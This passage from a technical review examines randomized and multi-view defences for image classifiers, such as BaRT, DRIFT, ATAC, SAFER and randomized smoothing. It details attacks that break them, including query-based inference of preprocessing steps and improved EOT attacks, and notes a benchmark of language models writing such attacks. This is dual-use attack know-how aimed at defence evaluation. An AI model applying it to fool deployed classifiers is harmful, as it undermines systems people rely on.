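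The choice of network behind the defence probably explains most of the gap. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the same PGD images fooled other undefended convolutional networks only 44% to 80% of the time. Random resizing is unlikely to make a network the attacker hadn't used easier to fool, so it presumably protected the ResNet-50 used to create the images. If so, the 98.2% and 100% are gray-box results. In the 2025 tests, the input diversity attack fooled an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 on 9.4% of pictures without random resizing. If the random steps were tested on that same network, they lowered the attack's success rate by little more than one percentage point.

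Taking several random copies per step also strengthens transfer. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, Zhao and colleagues found that the transfer success rate of input diversity rose from 65.4% with one copy to 76.5% with 20. None of the four later methods they tested, which also alter the picture at each step, did better when given the same number of copies.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks and found some much stronger than input diversity. When the attacks were computed on a ResNet-50, input diversity fooled Inception v3 on 57.1% of pictures, and a variant that averages over several resizings fooled it on 91.0%. The best method of this family, OPS, combines many transformations with random perturbations of the picture and fooled it on 98.7%.

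Those three figures are for undefended classifiers, but Wang and colleagues also attacked a classifier that votes over copies of the image with Gaussian noise added, a later defence related to region-based classification. Input diversity succeeded against it 28.8% of the time and OPS 69.4%. Much of the 28.8% is probably error unrelated to the attack, because iterated FGSM, which hardly transfers, reached 26.2%.

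Input diversity can help or hurt the attacker, depending on the surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) kept the attack fixed and changed only the surrogate. With an ordinary ResNet-50, random resizing at every step raised average success on four undefended ImageNet networks from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered success from 76.0% to 65.7%. As a candidate explanation, Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing shifts the gradient away from the right direction on both kinds of network, and helps only where the gradient is noisy enough for the randomness to average out some of the noise. Their evidence for the effect is good on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but the pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100.

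Someone who tests a defence using input diversity may therefore overrate the defence if the surrogate is adversarially trained. This is less clear for defences that resize images at random, because Jiang and Chen's targets did not do so. Against such a defence, optimising the perturbation on resized images also prepares it for the defence's resizing.

Cropping-rescaling is much harsher than any of these transformations, since each crop discards 84% of the picture. A transfer attacker who knows about the crops can include them in $T$, but the figures for random resizing don't show how well that would work.

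### Attacks that use only the returned label

Some attackers have no surrogate either and learn only from the labels a system returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced an early method of this kind, the Boundary Attack. The attacker starts from an image that already gets a wrong label. It can look very different from the original. The attacker then moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that preserve the wrong label. HopSkipJumpAttack is a later label-only method.

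Real systems usually crop or shrink a picture before the network receives it. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) notes that many tests of transfer attacks instead feed the altered image straight into the target network, and finds that networks look less vulnerable when the normal resizing and cropping are included.

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measured how the attacker's knowledge affects label-only attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18. A pixel that the system crops away cannot change the label, so an attacker who keeps altering it wastes queries and part of the perturbation budget. The table shows the average change that an untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack needed. The Euclidean lengths come from the paper, and the RMS values, in grey levels, are calculated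 from those lengths and the image size.

| Step before the network | Unaware: length | Unaware: RMS | Aware: length | Aware: RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 0.9 |

Sitawarin and colleagues describe attacks as up to seven times less effective against a system with a preprocessing step such as cropping or rescaling. That is right when the change to the picture is measured by Euclidean length, but this length adds up over all the pixel values, and a larger picture has more of them. Measured per pixel value, an attacker unaware of the step does as well against cropping and nearest-pixel shrinking as against the bare network. Nearest-pixel shrinking keeps only about one pixel in 21, so an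 attacker who knows which pixels are kept can leave the rest unchanged, while the unaware attacker misses this saving. Bilinear shrinking, however, hinders the unaware attacker by both measures.

### How the attacker gets around the crop

An aware attacker first shrinks or crops the picture to the network's own input size. The system then passes it on unchanged, and any label-only attack works as if it were facing the network directly. Once this attack has found a small adversarial image $x'_m$, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the full-size original $x_o$ that shrinks to it. Since shrinking is multiplication by a matrix $M$, the answer has a closed form:

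$$x'_o = x_o + M^{+}(x'_m - Mx_o)$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which picks the shortest of all the changes that give the required result. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels shrink to their average, and the attack needs that average to rise by 0.1. Raising one pixel by 0.2 would do it, with a length of 0.2. The pseudo-inverse raises both by 0.1, with a length of 0.14.

This shortcut doesn't work for rounding or JPEG compression, so Sitawarin and colleagues steer the random test changes towards directions that survive those steps. Knowing the steps can help much less when a system applies several in a row. For a system that shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 256 pixels, crops it to 224 and stores it as whole grey levels, this knowledge reduced the length of a targeted change only from 122 to 98.

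*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, a slightly earlier study, also exploits weaknesses in both the scaling step and the classifier with one label-only attack. It finds that most existing defences of the scaling step are ineffective against this attack.

All this assumes that the attacker knows the steps. Sitawarin and colleagues show how to infer them:

1. Find two images that differ by one grey level in one pixel and still get different labels. This takes about 40 queries.
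2. Guess a preprocessing step, for example bilinear shrinking to 224 pixels.
3. Alter both images in a way that the guessed step would remove completely.
4. Send them in. If the guess is right, neither label changes. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably flip, because both images lie right at the boundary.

They tested this on public models on Hugging Face, ten for each kind of preprocessing step. Finding a central crop took 52 queries on average, because the attacker can narrow down its size by binary search. Finding an arbitrary resize took 632, but only 49 if the attacker tried common sizes first. The attacks kept improving for about 10,000 queries, and attackers who had not inferred the preprocessing step never caught up with those who had.

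The steps in these tests were fixed. Random crops or noise would disrupt the inference, since two images at the boundary may change label from one query to the next by chance. Suppose a defence labels one noisy copy per query and returns the wrong label 55% of the time. An attacker would have to repeat the query about 400 times to be about 98% sure that the wrong label has the majority. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which small amounts of random noise hampered all the label-only attacks then in use.

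Voting removes most of this advantage. If the wrong label has 55% of the hypercube, a vote over 1,000 copies returns it more than 99.9% of the time, so a single query is enough to identify the majority label. This may be why HopSkipJumpAttack did so well against region-based classification on MNIST. Averaging over 30 crops removes some of the advantage, but less than voting does. However, an attacker who suspects cropping-rescaling has less to infer, because Guo and colleagues published the number and size of the crops.

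## Adding more kinds of randomness and more views

Cropping-rescaling and region-based classification each rely on a single kind of random change. Later defences use many kinds at once, or combine the results from many views in more elaborate ways. The extra complexity gives lasting protection if it forces the attacker to make a larger change to the image. If it merely makes a small change harder to find, the protection lasts only until someone designs a better attack.

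### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT, in 2019. For each copy of a picture, the defender draws several transformations from a pool of about 30, gives each a random strength and applies them in random order. The pool includes crops, noise, blurring, colour changes and JPEG compression. The network labels every copy, and the defender takes the majority label. Drawing five transformations from 26 gives 7.9 million possible sequences, not counting the strengths, compared with 18,225 possible crops in cropping-rescaling.

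The BaRT paper reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy must have been about 4% or less, so the ratio reflects a weak baseline as well as a strong defence.

Sitawarin and colleagues re-examined BaRT in their study of random transformations. BaRT's designers helped with the details but could not release their code or weights, so the group built its own version. It lacked the computing power for a thorough study on ImageNet and used Imagenette, a subset with ten classes and full-size photographs. The attacker could change each value by up to 16 grey levels and took 40 PGD steps with EOT. The table gives accuracy in per cent for different ways of computing the gradient:

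| Transformations in the pool | No attack | Imitation networks | Identity | Exact where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26, some not differentiable | 88.1 | 52.3 | 36.5 | 25.2 |
| 21, all differentiable | 87.4 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 26.1 |

BaRT's designers had used the imitation networks, small networks trained to copy each transformation. With the differentiable pool, 39 points of apparent robustness came only from using these networks. They failed partly because of their limited reach across the picture. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that they also failed because they were trained on untouched pictures, while in the attack most of them receive pictures that other transformations have already altered. The attacker also multiplies the derivatives of several transformations, so one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

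In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tested BaRT on ImageNet itself, with five transformations per copy and an attack budget of only four grey levels. On four networks, its accuracy on unattacked pictures was 51% to 74%. An attack combining BPDA and EOT reduced this to 5% to 11%. When they adapted AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, in the same way, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9%.

Using ten transformations instead of five lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by 11 to 14 points. Even against a PGD attack that did not account for the defence, the extra transformations raised accuracy by only one to seven points.

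### Tuning the defence, then the attack

BaRT might have failed because its designers chose the wrong transformations or the wrong strengths. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore tried to build the strongest defence of this kind. They collected 33 differentiable transformations and used Bayesian optimisation, an automated search, to set how often and how strongly to apply each. They averaged the network's probabilities over the transformed copies because this worked better than a majority vote.

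| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Imagenette, 16 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 89.0 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| Their improved attack | 29.9 | 6.3 |

On Imagenette, ordinary EOT removed only 18 points of accuracy, whereas against cropping-rescaling, one random crop per step was enough to fool the network on nearly every picture. AutoAttack did even worse than EOT, partly because each of its attacks usually stops at the first wrong label, which may be due to a lucky draw when the defence is random.

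The gradients vary much more from draw to draw when the defender chains many transformations together. Let $\sigma^2$ bound this variance. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after $T$ steps is then

$$O\left(\frac{1}{T}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

When $\sigma$ is large, the second term dominates, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. Attacking a neural network is not a convex problem, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that the attacks whose gradients varied least were also the strongest.

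They made three changes to ordinary EOT. Instead of averaging the cross-entropy losses of the copies, they averaged the logits and maximised

$$\max_{j\neq y}\bar{Z}_j-\bar{Z}_y$$

where $\bar{Z}_j$ is the average logit of class $j$ and $y$ is the true label. With averaged logits, even a copy that the network labels correctly with high confidence counts in full.

They also halved the gradients through the network's main blocks relative to those through its shortcut connections, a trick from work on transfer attacks. Finally, they added momentum, using six running sums of past gradients that decay at different rates. With this momentum but the old loss, accuracy fell to 23%. With the new loss and the rescaled gradients but no momentum, it fell only to 51%. With all three changes, it fell to 6%.

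Sitawarin and colleagues did not report results for this improved attack on BaRT itself, so the 25% in the first table is probably also too high.

The comparison with adversarial training is also unfavourable. TRADES, in the table below, is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered pictures against robustness:

| Defence | Imagenette, no attack | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
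|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD examples | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 46.9 |
| Random transformations | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8 | 8.7 | 80.7 | 41.3 |

TRADES was less than two points behind random transformations on unaltered Imagenette pictures and 27 points ahead under attack. Combining adversarial training with the random transformations helped on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on Imagenette. Adversarial training needs the same gradients as the attack, so a defence that is hard to attack is also hard to train this way. The attack needs more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levels off, but the group could run only 50 per training example, so the network learned from weak adversarial examples.

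### Filters with conflicting gradients

Guesmi and Shafique argue that transformation defences fail because the gradients under different random draws of the transformation still point in similar directions. Their defence, DRIFT, puts four small filters in front of an unchanged network and picks one at random for each prediction. Training adjusts the filters so that the network labels pictures correctly through each one, while pushing the filters' gradients towards right angles to each other. It also uses adversarial examples made on the network without the filters.

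On ImageNet, with perturbations of at most four grey levels, DRIFT kept between 48% and 57% accuracy against PGD with EOT, depending on the network. Without the two training terms that separate the gradients, it kept less than 10%. Most of the percentages for the ResNet are multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of about 189 pictures and a standard error of nearly four points. Even so, an improvement of about 50 points is far too large to be chance.

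The large benefit from separating four gradients is harder to explain. If the four gradients have equal length and are at right angles, a change along their sum has half as much effect through each filter as a change of the same length aimed at that filter alone. An attacker who aims at all four then needs a change twice as long. Ordinary ImageNet networks fail under changes averaging well below one grey level, so doubling the length should still leave the attacker within a budget of four. The filters may help in ways this simple model leaves out, but the attack may also have been too weak.

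Guesmi and Shafique's own tests point to a weak attack. Their main results average five random draws per step. With more draws, accuracy on a vision transformer (a network that processes the picture as a grid of patches) keeps falling:

| Budget in grey levels | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.6 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 24.8 | 18.5 |

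Five random draws miss any given filter 24% of the time. An attacker could get the exact average gradient with less computation by using each of the four filters once per step, but the table doesn't include this attack. Guesmi and Shafique checked that the gradients are neither vanishing nor wrong, which is evidence against the simplest kinds of gradient masking. Even with correct gradients, 40 steps with a noisy average may not find the best change.

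The comparison by DRIFT's designers also makes adversarial training look weaker than it is. Their adversarially trained ResNet kept 16% accuracy under PGD and 3% under AutoAttack. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack, the best adversarially trained ImageNet network had reached nearly 60% by 2023, with pixel changes also limited to four grey levels. DRIFT scored lower than that even in its designers' own tests.

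### Averaging features over shifted copies

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, average what the network computes partway through, instead of its final predictions. The name comes from signal processing, where engineers recover a faint signal from a coarse instrument by disturbing the input in many ways and averaging the readings. The defender does the following:

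1. Shift the picture by every combination of up to $d$ pixels horizontally and vertically, filling the gaps with zeros. With $d=3$ this gives 49 copies.
2. Run each copy through the network up to a chosen layer. The result is a feature map, a grid of numbers that still follows the layout of the picture.
3. Shift each feature map back so that they all line up, and average them.
4. Run the remaining layers once on the average.

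Because the defender uses every shift up to $d$, this version involves no randomness, and an attacker can compute the exact gradient without sampling.

Lao and colleagues argue that the object lines up again after step 3 but the attacker's effect on the features does not. If the effects in $N$ copies are uncorrelated, averaging shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, or 7 for 49 copies. More generally, if they have equal size and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the fraction that remains is

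$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

They measured correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in the layers of an ImageNet vision transformer, under an attack that took all the shifts into account. At the last layer, where $\rho$ is about 0.36, the formula gives 0.61, so averaging 49 copies would remove about 39% of the attacker's effect, instead of the 86% it would remove if $\rho$ were zero. Adding more copies would hardly help, because the fraction that remains cannot fall below $\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.60.

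The same transformer labelled about 73% of unattacked ImageNet pictures correctly. Under PGD with a budget of four grey levels, its accuracy was 42.5% with 49 shifted copies. Based on Lao and colleagues' figures for the recovered accuracy, it would have been about 4% without the copies. At eight grey levels, the defended network's accuracy was 25.8%.

These ImageNet figures do not come from an attack aimed at the defence. Lao and colleagues ran such an attack on ImageNet to measure the correlations, but reported accuracy against an informed attacker only for CIFAR-10. There they added the shifts to a network already trained on PGD examples. The budget was eight grey levels, and "combined" counts a picture as correct only if it survives FGSM, two versions of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack:

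| Defence | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Combined | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.0 | 46.4 | 45.9 | 44.1 |
| With shifts, attacker unaware | 84.9 | 55.2 | 53.7 | 49.8 |
| With shifts, attacker informed | 84.9 | 52.4 | 51.0 | – |

The shifts appear to add about five points against an informed attacker, while most of the robust accuracy comes from the training. The last row cannot be the worst case, as Lao and colleagues call it, because AutoAttack left only 49.8% accuracy without taking the shifts into account. An informed attacker could use the same attack and probably improve on it.

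They also count the memory needed for an informed attack as an advantage. Attacking a single ImageNet-sized picture took 10.6 gigabytes, compared with 346 megabytes for the undefended network. Many graphics cards have that much memory, and the attacker can get the same answer with far less by computing the gradient at the averaged feature map once and then passing it back through the shifted copies one at a time.

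Another defence of this family, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), gives the network several noisy versions of the picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was high. Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr attributed much of this accuracy to gradient masking caused by the noise and the method of combining layers. They removed most of the reported robustness with standard adaptive techniques.

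### An accuracy that rises under attack

The CLIP model maps pictures and sentences to vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) uses several views of the picture to correct its embedding.

The defender makes five views, by flipping the picture and rotating it by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. Let $f$ be the embedding of the original picture and $m$ the average embedding of the five views. If the picture is adversarial, the views should all move away from $f$ in roughly the same direction, towards the true class. The defender measures how well the five directions agree, using their average cosine similarity with the mean direction. If it exceeds 0.85, the defender replaces $f$ with

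$$f^* = f + 7(m-f)$$

and otherwise leaves it alone. The factor of 7 carries the embedding well beyond the average of the views. (In the paper's formulas the correction has the opposite sign, which would move the embedding away from the views. That contradicts the explanation, so it is probably a slip.)

Su and Balogh tested the method on 13 datasets, not including ImageNet. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of four grey levels, average accuracy was 0.1% without the defence and 80.9% with it. On unattacked pictures, the defended model's accuracy was only 60.2%. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so worst-case accuracy under attack cannot exceed accuracy on the same pictures without an attack. The 80.9% is therefore the result of a flawed attack.

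Su and Balogh explain the flaw themselves. An untargeted attack uses the true label to push the embedding directly away from the right class, so reversing the push reveals the label. They confirmed this by raising the budget to half the full range of pixel values, which is enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey square. The defence still reached 88.7% accuracy on six of the datasets, because it was recovering the label from the attack rather than from the picture. Against a targeted attack, which does not use the true label, accuracy on the same six datasets was 35.4% at the original budget.

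They then designed two attacks on the defence. One is meant to keep the directions inconsistent so that the correction never starts. The other triggers the correction and maximises the loss after it. On another selection of six datasets, where ordinary PGD had left 76.7%, the first attack left 24.3% and the second 7.2%. Both used only ten steps and took about 0.65 seconds per picture. Su and Balogh describe the remaining robustness as "nontrivial" and regard the longer running time as an extra benefit, but an attacker could easily run many more steps.

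Neither randomness nor more views improved the method. When Su and Balogh applied the flips and rotations at random instead of always using the same five, accuracy under ordinary PGD fell from 77% to 33% on average over five datasets. Using ten fixed views instead of five lowered it to 66%.

An earlier CLIP defence called test-time counterattack changes the picture again before classifying it, to move it away from the attacker's version. Su and Balogh's attacks reduced its accuracy from 16.5% to less than 3%. Lao and colleagues added their shifted copies to it and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 38.5% to 48.1% under PGD with a budget of one grey level. They report no attack aimed at the combination.

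### Deciding which views to trust

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) defends classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to the unlabelled pictures they receive. Adversarial pictures do extra damage to such classifiers because they also distort the adjustments. The defence, SAFER, makes four random views of each picture, using at most three operations per view, one of which must be a blur or another filter that removes fine detail. The defender compares the network's internal features across the original and the four views, discards whichever agrees least with the rest, and averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to those that agree best.

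Koziak and Guo tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using adversarial pictures made on a separate network with a perturbation budget of eight grey levels. When every picture was adversarial, a standard adaptive classifier got 27.8% right on average, and SAFER raised this to 79.8%. A plain average of the same kinds of views reached 76.8%, and JPEG compression alone reached 75.8%. Removing the high frequencies gave 65.9%, and blurring gave 37.6%. The choice of transformation mattered much more than SAFER's weighting, which added three points to the plain average.

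Koziak and Guo limit their claim to attackers who craft pictures on another network. In a supplementary test on the paintings, they attacked the defended classifier through its random views. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% with one draw per step and to 6% or 7% with eight, compared with 1% or 2% without the defence. They give the starting accuracy as 80% to 84%, but that matches unattacked pictures, and their figure for transferred attacks on the paintings is about 73%. The weighted and plain averages gave nearly the same results, so they attribute the weakness to the random views rather than to the rule for combining them.

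### Automating the attacks

Koziak and Guo tested their defence against an informed attacker and reported that it failed, but for BaRT, another group designed the effective attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can design such attacks on their own. The model writes and runs an attack against a defence, and its score is the attack's success rate. The benchmark covers image defences because researchers have published so many of them. Its designers judged the task hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025, since adversarial-example defences are usually much easier to break than traditional security systems.

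An agent that could do this reliably would let designers check a defence before publishing it. A failed automated attack would still be weak evidence of robustness. AutoAttack is also automated, and it left the tuned random transformations with 85% accuracy, which a better attack reduced to 6%.

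## When a vote comes with a proof

If a proof shows that no change to an image within a stated limit can alter its label, it holds against every attack within that limit, including future ones. Voting suits such proofs because an attacker has to change many votes to change the result. For a vote over noisy copies like Cao and Gong's, a useful proof requires much stronger noise than they used, a network trained to handle that noise and a measurement of how decisive the vote is. A vote over crops can also come with a proof, but only against an attacker confined to one part of the image.

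### Gaussian noise and the certified radius

Randomized smoothing is a vote over copies of a picture with Gaussian noise added. If $f$ is the network and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, Cohen and colleagues define the smoothed classifier as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the network gives the most common label to a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up to a share $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote returns the same label for every picture within a Euclidean distance of

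$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. $R$ is called the certified radius.

The proof treats the noisy copies of the original as a cloud of points around $x$. The copies of the altered picture form the same cloud, shifted by the attacker's change $\delta$. The defender knows only that the network labels a share $p_A$ of the first cloud "dog", so the proof has to assume the arrangement of "dog" points that loses the most when the cloud moves. By an argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics, the worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with "dog" on the near side. This boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$,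 and the shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by $\|\delta\|_2$. The share of "dog" can therefore fall no lower than

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The two limits meet when $\|\delta\|_2 = R$.

This argument does not depend on how the network works. The radius is also the largest that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone can justify, because a network with this flat boundary would fail just beyond it. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii. In *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, Zhang and Liang (2019) bounded how well any classifier could tell the two clouds apart, which for Gaussian noise guarantees the label up to a distance of $\sigma(p_A-p_B)$. They improved on this by also replacing each noisy pixel with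 the nearest of a few representative colours, but on ImageNet they tested the method with PGD attacks.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28+1.28)$, or 0.64, whereas Zhang and Liang's bound for plain Gaussian noise gives 0.40. An attacker who changes only one pixel value would have to move it by more than 163 grey levels to exceed the 0.64 radius. But if the attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture equally, the guarantee covers a change of only $0.64/\sqrt{150{,}528} = 0.00165$ per value, or 0.42 of one grey level. A change of eight grey levels in every value has a Euclidean length of 12.2, about 19 times the certified radius.

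The guarantee still rules out some real attacks. OptMargin's changes to ImageNet pictures had an average length of 0.52, so a radius of 0.64 would cover a typical one. But certifying a radius that large takes strong noise. Gaussian noise as weak as the uniform noise in He and colleagues' ImageNet test could certify a radius of at most about 0.04, even if 100,000 copies all agreed. That is shorter than the smallest changes that fooled the undefended network, which averaged 0.27.

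In practice, the defender computes the radius around the received picture, which an attacker may already have altered. If the change is shorter than $R$, the original lies within the radius, so the exact vote gives it the same label. That label may still be wrong, since the proof covers only its stability.

### Estimating the vote

As in region-based classification, the defender has to estimate the shares from random copies:

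1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the bound for $p_A$. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because a label chosen for doing well in the first batch may have done so by chance. The formula in step 4 assumes the worst case for $p_B$, in which every remaining copy has the same wrong label.

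If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.897 and the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.63, almost the exact value. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the bound is only 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of no more than $3.81\sigma$.

A defender who only wants a label can use fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' classifier returns the label with the most votes if it beats the runner-up by more than chance would explain, and otherwise abstains. With 100 copies split between two labels and an allowed error rate of 0.1%, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

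An attacker can make the classifier abstain even inside the certified radius. The proof guarantees that the true winner stays ahead in the exact vote, but an attacker can reduce its lead to almost nothing, and a vote over a limited sample will then usually abstain. Where this matters, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying that the lead stays above a minimum, which would make the radius smaller.

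*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more copies. The second objection seems overstated, because for a unanimous vote, reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. A stronger objection is that the method needs many network runs to begin with, which *LipNeXt* puts at thousands to tens of thousands per picture.

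### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures for each value of $\sigma$ and tested 500 ImageNet pictures. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Euclidean radius | Grey levels if spread evenly | $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy, no attack |
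|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 37 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of untouched pictures correctly. Certifying a third of a grey level lowered that accuracy by nine points, and certifying two grey levels lowered it by 32. At a radius of 2.0, certified accuracy was 19%. (Cohen and colleagues list $\sigma = 0.5$ for that radius, but with 100,000 copies that setting could certify at most 1.91, so they probably meant 1.0.) Certifying one picture took 110 seconds on one graphics card, so the 50,000 validation images would take about two months. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

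The largest improvement on these 2019 figures came from removing the noise before classification. Because the proof applies to any $f$, the defender can use a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier as $f$. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and others used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser and certified 71% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% in 2019.

Two later papers refine this approach. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise the defender added, so the classifier receives slightly distorted pictures. Training the classifier to withstand this distortion gave the best certified accuracy yet on ImageNet for changes measured by Euclidean distance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the denoising to each picture and improved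 both certified and ordinary accuracy.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed for certification by nearly a factor of ten. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of the noise's effect, based on a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing.

None of this makes it practical to certify a classifier against the usual budget of eight grey levels per value. That would take a radius of 12.2, which requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white, even if all 100,000 copies agreed. The gap between what the proofs cover and what attackers can do supports the view in *Position* (2025) that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

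### What uniform noise can certify

A vote with uniform noise, like Cao and Gong's, can have a certificate too. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, worked out certified radii for many noise distributions, including this one. Let the noise on each value lie between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and let the network give the winning label to a share $\rho$ of the hypercube. If the attacker changes the picture by $v$, the hypercube moves with it. The old and new hypercubes overlap in a share of their volume equal to

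$$\prod_j\Big(1-\frac{|v_j|}{2\lambda}\Big) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\sum_j |v_j|}{2\lambda}$$

In the worst case, the winning label filled all of the volume left behind and none of the volume gained. It still keeps its majority if

$$\sum_j |v_j| < 2\lambda\Big(\rho-\tfrac12\Big)$$

This limits the sum of all the changes, known as the $L_1$ distance. The argument also holds if the defender clips the noisy values to between 0 and 1, as Sharad and colleagues did, because the clipping can be treated as part of the network. It does not hold exactly for Cao and Gong's hypercube, because the hypercube changes shape near 0 or 1.

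With $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the limit is 0.016, or about four grey levels added up over the whole picture. If the attacker changes every value equally, the guarantee covers only about 0.00003 of a grey level per value. Even a unanimous vote would raise the limit only to 0.02. The sum of the absolute changes is always at least as large as their Euclidean length, so a typical OptMargin change was far larger than a proof could have covered.

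Against attackers limited by the sum of their changes, though, uniform noise works better than the alternatives that Yang and colleagues tested. With it, they certified 55% of ImageNet pictures at an $L_1$ radius of 0.5 and 25% at 4.0, compared with 48% and 14% for the best earlier method, which used Laplace noise. Adding a training step that makes predictions more stable under noise raised the uniform-noise figures to 60% and 39%. A radius of 4.0 requires noise of at least four times the distance from black to white in either direction. Within that radius, an attacker can change four pixel values completely, or all 150,528 of them by only 0.007 of a grey level each.

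Yang and colleagues also proved that, for changes spread over every value, the certified change per value has to shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of values $n$ grows, whatever noise the defender chooses. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. The limit applies when the defender uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise. A defender could do better by measuring more about the network, but the one method they cite for this was about 100 times slower.

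### Votes over crops against a patch

In a patch attack, the attacker can replace everything inside one small square of the picture, for instance with a printed sticker, but nothing outside it. A crop that misses the patch is the same as before the attack, so its vote cannot change. The proof therefore only has to count the crops that touch the patch.

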